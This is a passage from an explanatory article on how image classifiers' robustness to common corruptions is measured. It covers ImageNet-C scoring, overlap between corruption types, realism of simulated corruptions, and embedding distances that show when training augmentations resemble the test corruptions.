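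Corruptions that barely raised AlexNet's error can strongly affect the relative measure, because it divides by that small increase. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG compression. Its relative mCE is 117.9, and this one value accounts for 8.6 points, or almost half, of the excess over AlexNet's 100.

Either average can also hide differences between severities. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark whose distortions increase gradually, tests models on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths. The models' ranking changed with the strength, so the best model for a slight loss of contrast may not be the best for a severe one.

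### Scores since 2019

Training methods soon lowered ResNet-50's 2019 score. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports an mCE of 65.3 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the method that chains several image operations. The paper also introduces DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through a second network whose internal workings are deliberately disturbed. DeepAugment alone reached 60.4, and the two methods together reached 53.6. The combination reached 44.5 on ResNeXt-101, a larger network.

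*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports how much accuracy newer networks lose on corrupted images. DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, classified 84.5 per cent of clean images correctly, but 73.5 per cent under shot noise and about 67 per cent under either motion blur or snow. DeiT, another transformer, did slightly better on all three corruptions. A ResNet-50 in the same comparison fell from 80.1 per cent on clean images to 56.3 under shot noise, 47.6 under motion blur and 44.3 under snow.

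Larger networks do not always bring a worthwhile gain in robustness. When Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues enlarged a ResNet from 50 to 152 and then 500 layers, its mCE fell from 80.6 to 74.0 and then 68.5. But Wang and colleagues, who compare many more designs in a 2024 version of their survey, conclude that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data. They consider the gains from large models negligible given the extra computing required.

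The 2024 figures are too old to show how well the best models of late 2026 perform on ImageNet-C. The results that Siedel and colleagues reported in December 2025 do not show this either, because they come from benchmarks with small images and far fewer labels than ImageNet's thousand.

### Related corruptions count several times

Seven of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C are noises or blurs, so they make up almost half of the mCE. If training against one of the three noises also protects a network against the other two, the mCE counts a single improvement three times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) points out that researchers usually have no objective rule for choosing test corruptions.

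Their overlapping score measures this effect for any two corruptions, $c_1$ and $c_2$. They train three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean pictures, $m_1$ on pictures partly corrupted with $c_1$, and $m_2$ on pictures partly corrupted with $c_2$. They then test all three on clean pictures and on pictures with each corruption. The robustness $R_c^m$ of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ is its accuracy under $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The score is

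$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.60 to blur. Training on blur raises it to 0.90 and training on noise raises it to 0.75, so training on noise brings half the benefit. If training on blur brings a quarter as much benefit against noise as training on noise does, the overlapping score is (0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. Identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't help against the other.

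Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C types, using a subset of 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs. This took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. The two designs gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly.

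They then split the benchmark into two parts, one with the eight corruption types that overlap most (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and one with the other seven. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four versions trained for robustness. SIN+IN was trained on ordinary and artistically repainted pictures, and ANT was trained with noise chosen to cause errors. The other two use AugMix and DeepAugment. The last two columns of the table are for corruptions not in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints the edges of the picture a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square patch.

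| Training | Noises, blurs, pixelation | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All figures are corruption errors, so lower is better. The four methods reduced the error by 10 to 22 points on the first part and by only 5 to 10 on the second. The ranking of the methods can therefore depend on how many corruption types come from each part. Averaged over all 15 types in ImageNet-C, more than half of which come from the first part, ANT has an error of about 63.7 and AugMix 65.5. But AugMix has the lower error on the second part, and it would also have the lower average if fewer than a third of the types came from the first part.

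Border and obstruction had an overlapping score of zero with every ImageNet-C type. Three of the four methods made the network worse at handling these two corruptions, including DeepAugment, which has the best average on ImageNet-C. An engineer whose cameras collect mud or leaves on the lens could therefore choose the classifier with the best mCE and get more mistakes than the standard network would make.

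Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it does not overlap with any already included. This would prevent the double counting, but it would not settle how much weight each corruption should get. They consider robustness to several kinds of blur no more valuable than robustness to changes in lighting, which is reasonable for a general benchmark. But at a site where most bad pictures are blurred, a score dominated by blur would be closer to the average the engineer needs. The overlapping score is also unreliable for a corruption that the standard network already handles well, because its denominator is close to zero.

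### Selecting 15 corruptions from 31

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, describe how they chose corruptions for MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, in more detail than most papers do. They started with 31 corruptions from earlier research, trained networks on various combinations of them, and looked for groups of corruptions on which performance was very similar. Their four criteria for keeping a corruption were that it should cause errors, leave the digit readable, plausibly occur in practice, and add breadth to the set.

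The benchmark is deliberately difficult. A simple network's accuracy fell from 99.22 per cent on clean digits to an average of 91.21 per cent on the benchmark, about 11 times as many errors. But the first criterion makes the benchmark's average differ from the one in the definition of corruption robustness. Mu and Gilmer adjusted each corruption's strength to expose the weaknesses of existing networks, so a frequent corruption that those networks handled well had little chance of being included. They left out JPEG compression and 15 other corruptions, but included a filter that reduces the digit to its outlines.

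Mu and Gilmer's experiments also show why the rule against training on the test corruptions matters. They trained a network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the unseen corruption was 91.7 per cent, barely above the 90.4 per cent of a network trained only on clean digits. When they trained on all 31, it rose to 98.0 per cent. Compared with training only on clean digits, leaving one corruption out changed accuracy on some unseen corruptions much more than the average. It rose from 56 to 87 per cent for digits shifted sideways or vertically, but fell from 91 to 75 per cent for digits with a stripe of inverted pixels. Training on many corruptions therefore did not reliably improve accuracy on a new one, at least with this small network.

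### Choosing corruptions for realism

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, chose theirs to look more like what a camera records. Most of their 20 corruptions use the three-dimensional shape of the scene. When the camera moves, nearby objects blur more than distant ones, and when it focuses on something close, the background goes soft. For fog, they use the standard optical formula

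$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clean pixel, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. The factor $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With $\beta = 0.05$ per metre, $t(x)$ is 61 per cent for a sign 10 metres away and 5 per cent for one 60 metres away.

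ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used another network to estimate depth. To check this method, they corrupted 1,280 images with known depths twice, once using the true depths and once using estimates. A test network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" tested realism by comparing its near-focus and far-focus pictures with ones made in Adobe After Effects, commercial software for photorealistic effects. The test network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur, which ignores depth, matched After Effects less well. This is good evidence that using depth makes simulated focus more realistic, but weaker evidence about the other corruptions. The pictures used as the standard were also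 computer-generated, because labelled photographs with real faults are scarce.

The 3D set is only slightly less repetitive than the older one. Kar and colleagues compared a subset of the corruptions and found that the errors caused by two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.28 within the 3D set, 0.32 within the older set and 0.30 between the two sets. When they applied the 3D corruptions to ImageNet, classifiers mostly ranked as they had on ImageNet-C. However, ANT, for example, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but performed about the same as AugMix on the 3D version. Kar and colleagues describe their set as a starting point and say that they did not balance its types. Other researchers have built more sets, such as ImageNet-C-bar, whose ten types look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C.

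### Does the score predict accuracy on real photographs?

Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It compared results on artificially altered pictures, including 38 kinds of corruption, with results on several collections of unaltered photographs. These collections included ImageNetV2, which other researchers gathered by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's original test pictures; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of settings; and two sets of video frames.

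More accurate models tend to do better on every collection, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 standard models that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the original test. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

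For example, the curve predicted that one very large network would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

Among models with some special training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Its correlation with effective robustness on ObjectNet was −0.01. Taori and colleagues concluded that averaging over many artificial corruptions does not produce a measure that also predicts robustness to natural changes in the data.

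For the two video collections, however, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52, possibly because video frames often contain motion blur and compression. In line with this explanation, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on one of the video collections by 6.3 points. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were not designed to contain low-quality pictures. A model can fail on them because an object appears from an unusual angle or in an unfamiliar setting, and there is little reason to expect training against noise to help with that.

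Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested networks on real blurry photographs, which they found by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry". They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes and compared ten networks' error rates on them with the networks' average error rates on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The standard ResNet-50 got 65 per cent of the artificially blurred pictures wrong and 58.7 per cent of the real ones. Using DeepAugment and AugMix together gave the lowest error rates on both tests, 45 per cent on the artificial blurs and 51.7 per cent on the real ones. The researchers concluded that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

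Their figures support this for blur. Across the ten networks, the correlation between the two error rates is about 0.87. It rises to about 0.94 without the one network trained on adversarial perturbations, which did badly on both tests. General accuracy can't explain the relationship, since the remaining nine networks all have error rates between about 22 and 25 per cent on clean pictures. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50 on clean pictures.

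However, a reduction of 20 points on artificial blur corresponded to a reduction of only 7 points on real blur. The engineer can expect the method that does better on ImageNet-C's blurs to do better on blurred photographs too, but by a much smaller margin.

The same study also contains evidence that improving the ImageNet-C score does not always protect against other changes in images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business in Google StreetView pictures from a new camera system, and tested them on pictures from an older one. The standard network's error rate rose from 27.2 to 28.6 per cent. With AugMix, which greatly improves the ImageNet-C score, it rose by the same amount, from 26.6 to 28.0 per cent. However, the change of camera did little damage even to the standard network.

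The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues showed that robustness to corruptions poorly predicts accuracy on photographs that differ in other ways. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues showed that results on artificial blur predict well how models rank on real blur. A claim of robustness to corruptions needs only evidence that results on artificial corruptions predict results on real ones, but it needs that evidence for other corruptions as well as blur.

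### Real weather and real cameras

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, extended the comparison to weather. Their models, all trained on the same collection of street scenes, do semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers tested them on scenes with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on photographs of similar places at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

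The average score under the artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real photographs. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to what it predicts. Artificial frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

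Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. Their 0.759 can't be compared directly with Taori and colleagues' 0.24, because it is a correlation between raw scores. A model that segments clean scenes well will probably do better in both tests, and this alone produces some correlation. That doesn't matter much to an engineer choosing among existing models, who wants the one that will do best, but it matters more for judging whether a new training method has made a model robust. The results also concern segmentation, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

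Researchers have also begun to test classifiers on faults produced by real cameras. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again. They varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening, and switched the ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures, whose noise and poor exposure come from a physical sensor rather than artificial corruptions.

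Existing augmentations did not cover these changes. When Baek and colleagues added pictures with real variations in light and camera settings to the training data, the classifier became more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. They also found that, with better camera settings, a small network could be about as accurate as much larger ones. For an engineer who controls the cameras, adjusting the exposure may be easier than looking for a more robust classifier.

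A photograph of a screen is still a limited substitute for an outdoor scene. The screen is flat and gives off its own light, and nothing on it moves, so a slow shutter brightens the picture without causing the blur that a passing car would outdoors. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse show printed photographs under six kinds of lighting instead of a screen under two, and its test set has 192,000 pictures instead of 64,000. The prints reflect the light in the room as ordinary objects do, but they are still flat and motionless.

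Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of physical camera faults usually provide no way to match their effects to the severity levels of artificial benchmarks. An engineer who measures the noise in a camera's night pictures therefore can't simply look up the corresponding ImageNet-C severity.

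## Checking whether the training method resembles the test corruptions

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types excludes only the exact operations in the benchmark. Training pictures can therefore look much like the test pictures without breaking the rule. A good score is then weak evidence of robustness to corruptions that the training pictures don't resemble, such as mud on the lens. Researchers can use embeddings to check for this resemblance. If an augmentation and a test corruption change a network's features in nearly the same way, the resemblance may explain the score.

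### Shifted copies that look like motion blur

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, demonstrated the problem with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with one basic type of transformation, either geometric, such as a sideways shift, or a change of colour. For every training picture, the program laid randomly transformed copies over one another. The training pictures did not include the benchmark's motion blur, but the networks trained with geometric transformations still did much better on motion-blurred test pictures than a network trained on clean pictures. The networks trained with colour changes did no better than the one trained on clean pictures.

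Suppose a row of six pixels has a sharp edge, with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifted right by one pixel it becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and shifted by two it becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The average of the three rows is 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1. A motion blur that averages each pixel with the two on its left turns the original row into the same values, so the network learns from blurred edges even though the training program has no blur function.

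The experiment borrowed its procedure from AugMix, which also overlays transformed copies of an image. Some of AugMix's success on the blurs in ImageNet-C may therefore have the same cause.

### Two distances between an augmentation and a corruption

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues needed an embedding for a transformation instead of a picture. They first train a network with only the default augmentation, so that the augmentations they want to study have no influence on its features. Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of a picture $x$ in the network's last hidden layer. The embedding of a transformation $t$ is the average shift that it causes:

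$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\big]$$

Suppose there are only two pictures and each embedding has two numbers. If the transformation moves the first picture's embedding from (3, 4) to (4, 4) and the second's from (1, 2) to (2, 4), the shifts are (1, 0) and (1, 2), and $F(t)$ is their average, (1, 1). Mintun and colleagues average the shifts across 100 pictures. They compare two transformations by the straight-line distance between their embeddings, not by cosine similarity.

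An augmentation scheme makes random choices, so it corresponds to a cloud of such points, and so does a corruption with random settings. The obvious way to compare the two clouds is to measure the distance between their centres. Mintun and colleagues call this MMD, after a statistical measure named maximum mean discrepancy. Write $\mu_a$ for the centre of the augmentation scheme's cloud, which is the average of $F$ over its transformations, and $\mu_c$ for the centre of the corruption's cloud. Then

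$$d_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \| \mu_a - \mu_c \|$$

Their own measure, the minimal sample distance or MSD, looks for the single closest transformation. The program draws a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of transformations from the scheme, 100,000 in their experiments, and computes

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{t \in \mathbb{A}} \| F(t) - \mu_c \|$$

The two distances differ most when a scheme only occasionally produces something like the corruption. Suppose impulse noise shifts the features by (10, 0) and motion blur shifts them by (0, 10). A scheme that applies noise to 5 per cent of the pictures and blur to the rest has its centre at (0.5, 9.5), 13.4 away from the noise. A scheme that applies only blur is 14.1 away, so the two schemes have almost the same MMD to the noise. But about 5,000 of the first scheme's 100,000 sampled transformations are noise, so its minimal sample distance to noise is close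 to zero.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noise, MMD grew linearly, while the error rate and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. They attribute the low error rate to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. A full training run on CIFAR-10 uses about 5 million transformed pictures, so even a 1 per cent share amounts to 50,000 noisy pictures.

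A broad augmentation scheme can therefore produce samples close to many narrow corruptions even if its average is not close to any of them. This is why the minimal sample distance is measured from the average of the corruption to the closest sample of the augmentation.

### How well the distance predicts errors

For a larger test, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic transformations from AugMix, five of geometry and four of colour. Each subset of the nine defines a scheme, giving $2^9 = 512$ schemes. They trained a network with each scheme, measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and calculated the rank correlation between distance and error across the schemes. This correlation is 1 when distance and error rank the schemes identically and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

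The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 for the three noises and from 0.69 to 0.86 for the four blurs, and was between 0.65 and 0.68 for snow, frost, fog and contrast. It was much lower for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The weak JPEG result matters more than most of the strong ones to an engineer whose cameras compress every picture. Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much from one picture to the next for an average shift to represent it well. The pattern was similar when they computed the features with a different network, though the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08.

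For fog, the correlation across the 512 schemes was 0.68, but the distance did not predict the error of AutoAugment, a published method whose transformations come from an automatic search. Most other combinations of published methods and corruptions followed the general trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the picture, was close to all three noises and to frosted-glass blur, which resembles noise because it swaps neighbouring pixels at random.

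A correlation across schemes could also arise if schemes with more kinds of transformation simply train better networks, since they also have more chances of a close match. Two further results count against this explanation. Adding solarize, which inserts bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts did the reverse.

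The second result comes from an experiment that used only AugMix. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by their distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on subsets. Training on about 1,000 randomly chosen transformations worked as well as the full method. About 100 of the closest ones were enough to beat it, though only by around one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones made performance about five points worse. Since all the transformations came from the same family, their resemblance to the test corruptions probably explains much of the difference in performance.

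Siedel and colleagues later tested a measure related to MMD, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the spread of two sets of embeddings as well as their centres. Researchers use FID to judge computer-generated pictures, and an earlier study had claimed that generated training pictures with a low FID make classifiers more accurate and robust. Repainting generated pictures in the style of paintings raises their FID. For CIFAR-100, it rose from 3.3 with no pictures repainted to 13.1 with half repainted, yet robustness was highest with half repainted. For networks trained only on generated TinyImageNet pictures, robustness was highest when every picture was repainted, at an FID of 39. The experiment measured distance to the clean training pictures and not to any corruption, so it does not test the minimal sample distance. But it is another case in which a distance between whole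 distributions poorly predicted which training pictures would help.

### ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains a method's score, the method should do worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (usually read "ImageNet-C-bar"). They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online and produced each at ten severities, keeping the subject recognisable to people.

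A collection of very strong corruptions would lie far from ImageNet-C but would also be harder for every network. The researchers therefore considered only sets of ten corruptions on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. From 100,000 such sets, they calculated how much each corruption contributed to the distance from the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and kept the ten that contributed most. They used the distance between centres because the new corruptions and those in ImageNet-C are all narrow. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

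The ten chosen corruptions include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, cloudy "plasma" noise, sparkles, and distortions like those seen through moving water. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 networks on both benchmarks.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over standard, C | Gain over standard, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
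| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| SIN+IN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new benchmark, although the standard network did slightly better. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix keeps about 60 per cent of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. An engineer who looked only at the first column would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. (The last three rows are less strictly comparable, because those networks came from other researchers and had different training settings.)

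The drop probably doesn't mean that ImageNet-C-bar is harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from more data or a better design. The networks' errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points, with no consistent direction.

A training method can even make a network worse on a corruption it doesn't resemble. One corruption in the CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark imitates a lens that focuses colours in slightly different places, leaving coloured fringes. The standard network misclassified 42.9 per cent of these pictures, while the one trained with Patch Gaussian misclassified 59.5 per cent.

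The remaining gains on ImageNet-C-bar depend heavily on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and "blue noise" (a pattern of evenly scattered specks), AutoAugment's error would be 57.3 per cent and Patch Gaussian's 57.2, against 57.4 for the standard network. Both methods' gains almost disappear, while AugMix keeps an advantage of about three points. The calculation shows how easily an average over ten corruptions can change, but it doesn't prove that the gains were an accident, because Mintun and colleagues chose these two corruptions after seeing the results.

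The distance also works poorly for blue noise. Blue noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, and all the methods improved performance on it, but the embedding placed the two far apart. Mintun and colleagues suggest this may be because impulse noise has bright pixels and blue noise has dark ones. The distance can't account for the results of SIN+IN either, because its artistically repainted pictures look like none of the corruptions in either benchmark.

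A poor result on ImageNet-C-bar shows that a method's gains are narrow, which is a reason to doubt that they will extend to a real corruption that nobody has tested. It does not predict how well a classifier will do at a particular site, because few cameras will ever record a checkerboard or concentric sine waves.

### PRIME's distance between individual pictures

Modas and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why their method, PRIME, which combines random filters, warps and colour changes, scores higher than AugMix on ImageNet-C. They compared individual pictures instead of average shifts. They took 1,000 ImageNet training pictures and made all 75 corrupted versions of each. They also made 100 augmented versions of each, roughly the number a network sees during training. For every corrupted picture, they looked for the most similar augmented version of the same original.

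Let $\hat{x}_n^c$ be picture $n$ with corruption $c$, and $\tilde{x}_n^t$ its augmented version number $t$. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{1000 \times 75} \sum_{n=1}^{1000} \sum_{c=1}^{75} \min_{t} \Big\{ 1 - \cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_n^c), \phi(\tilde{x}_n^t)\big) \Big\}$$

The quantity in braces is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The embeddings come from SimCLRv2, a network that learned its features without labels. The table gives the results in thousandths.

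| Compared with the corrupted pictures | Average distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 25.4 | 6.4 |
| AugMix without overlaying | 20.6 | 3.6 |
| AugMix | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| PRIME without overlaying | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| PRIME | 7.7 | 1.6 |

A distance of 25.4 thousandths corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees between two embeddings, and 7.7 thousandths to about 7 degrees. Modas and colleagues conclude that PRIME's pictures come twice as close to the corruptions as AugMix's. This holds for the average distances, but the medians differ by a factor of only about 1.6. For each method, three quarters of the corrupted pictures have distances below the average, which is largely determined by a minority of very distant pictures. PRIME comes closer on both measures, but the average exaggerates its advantage for a typical picture.

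Overlaying transformed copies brought both methods closer to the corruptions. In Modas and colleagues' examples, a clean picture looks like shot noise when overlaid with a colour-changed copy, and like frost when overlaid with a filtered copy. In AugMix, a clean picture overlaid with two shifted copies looks like defocus blur, much as in Mintun and colleagues' first experiment.

Blur is the exception to PRIME's advantage. When Modas and colleagues looked at the closest matches, AugMix's images resembled the blurs more than PRIME's did. The ImageNet-C results fit this, with AugMix 5.1 points more accurate than PRIME on motion blur and 3.0 points more accurate on zoom blur, while PRIME is 21 points more accurate on Gaussian noise. This agreement makes the explanation more credible, but comparing two methods gives much weaker evidence than comparing 512 schemes.

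The measure covers only closeness to the fifteen corruption types in the benchmark, not to all plausible corruptions. A researcher who broke the rule against training on those types would get a distance close to zero, but the network might still fail on a type outside the benchmark, as Mu and Gilmer found with handwritten digits. A small distance can mean that the augmentations are broad enough to come close to almost any corruption, or that they happen to suit this benchmark. The distance alone doesn't show which is true, and only the first would support a claim of robustness to common corruptions in general.

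Measuring accuracy on other corruptions helps to distinguish general robustness from resemblance to the test corruptions. Modas and colleagues did this with ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions were chosen to be unlike the fifteen types in ImageNet-C. PRIME classified 49.6 per cent of the pictures in this benchmark correctly, compared with 46.5 for AugMix and 40.0 for a standard network. Its lead over AugMix was 3.1 points, about half its 6.7-point lead on ImageNet-C.

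### Holding out dissimilar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are tiny by this comparison, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic transformations. With so little data, standard practice in machine learning is to tune a method on one set and keep another for the final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend doing the same with corruptions, and making the two sets dissimilar. The four extra types supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, are too similar to the other 15.

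Researchers can choose dissimilar corruptions with an embedding distance or with the overlapping score of Laugros and colleagues, which compares corruptions by training on one and testing on the other. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) generates new benchmarks based on the same score. The score measures the effect on accuracy directly, so it does not depend on an embedding, which can misplace corruptions, as happened with blue noise. However, it is much slower to compute. The scores for ImageNet-C took two weeks, while Mintun and colleagues needed about an hour to collect the features for their distance, though on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10.

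Embeddings might also help an engineer choose test corruptions for a particular site. Mintun and colleagues suggest looking for artificial corruptions that resemble real ones as closely as possible. A fixed outdoor camera records nearly the same scene in clear weather and in fog, so the engineer could measure how the features shift between the two and look for a simulated fog that causes a similar shift. Mintun and colleagues also suggest that differences in how closely artificial corruptions resemble real ones may explain why Taori and colleagues disagreed with Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues about artificial corruptions, but they did not test this.

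Leaving the test corruptions out of training can greatly change the result, as a study of medical images shows. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) designed corruptions, such as air bubbles on microscope slides, for 12 collections of medical images, and also used them to augment the training images. They scored classifiers by the area under the curve. With two classes, this is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gets 50 per cent. Without augmentation, the average was 84.1. Training on the same corruptions as in the test raised it by 9.2 points. When they divided the corruptions into five groups, such as noise and blur, and tested each time on a group left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points.

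More than half of the improvement thus depended on training on the test corruptions. For one dataset of microscope images of tissue, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 0.9. RandAugment, a general-purpose method, gained 3.9 points on average, almost as much as the specially designed augmentations did on the groups left out. That comparison slightly favours RandAugment, because both it and the test change brightness and contrast.

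Siedel and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art corruption robustness", but their networks are also less accurate on a held-out set of dissimilar corruptions. Accuracy falls from 93.54 per cent on CIFAR-10-C to 88.4 per cent on the dissimilar set, and from 74.9 per cent on CIFAR-100-C to 64.3. For networks without the special training, accuracy on the two sets differs by no more than about 1.5 points, so the dissimilar set is hardly more difficult for them. Most of the improvement from the training remains on the dissimilar set, but a lead over a rival method may not. In shorter training runs on CIFAR-100, one version of the new method beat a combination of noise, blending and random transformations by 4.6 points on the standard corruptions and by 0.2 on the dissimilar ones. Siedel and colleagues don't report how NoisyMix, the previous best method, performs on the dissimilar set, and they beat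 it by less than one point on CIFAR-10-C.

The dissimilar set can also reveal benefits that the standard set understates. Training with Mixup and with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another, improved accuracy by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 9.8 points on the dissimilar corruptions.

One extra benchmark may still not be enough. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) reports tests of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and the 3D corruptions of Kar and colleagues. The table shows each method's accuracy gain over standard training, in percentage points.

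| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| PRIME | 10.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Added sine waves | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

AugMix and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation to each picture, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. AugMix does better on ImageNet-C-bar and TrivialAugment does better on the 3D corruptions, so which one looks more robust depends on the held-out set. AugMix also improved results slightly more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, unlike in Mintun and colleagues' experiments. How much less a method helps on dissimilar corruptions therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers train the network.

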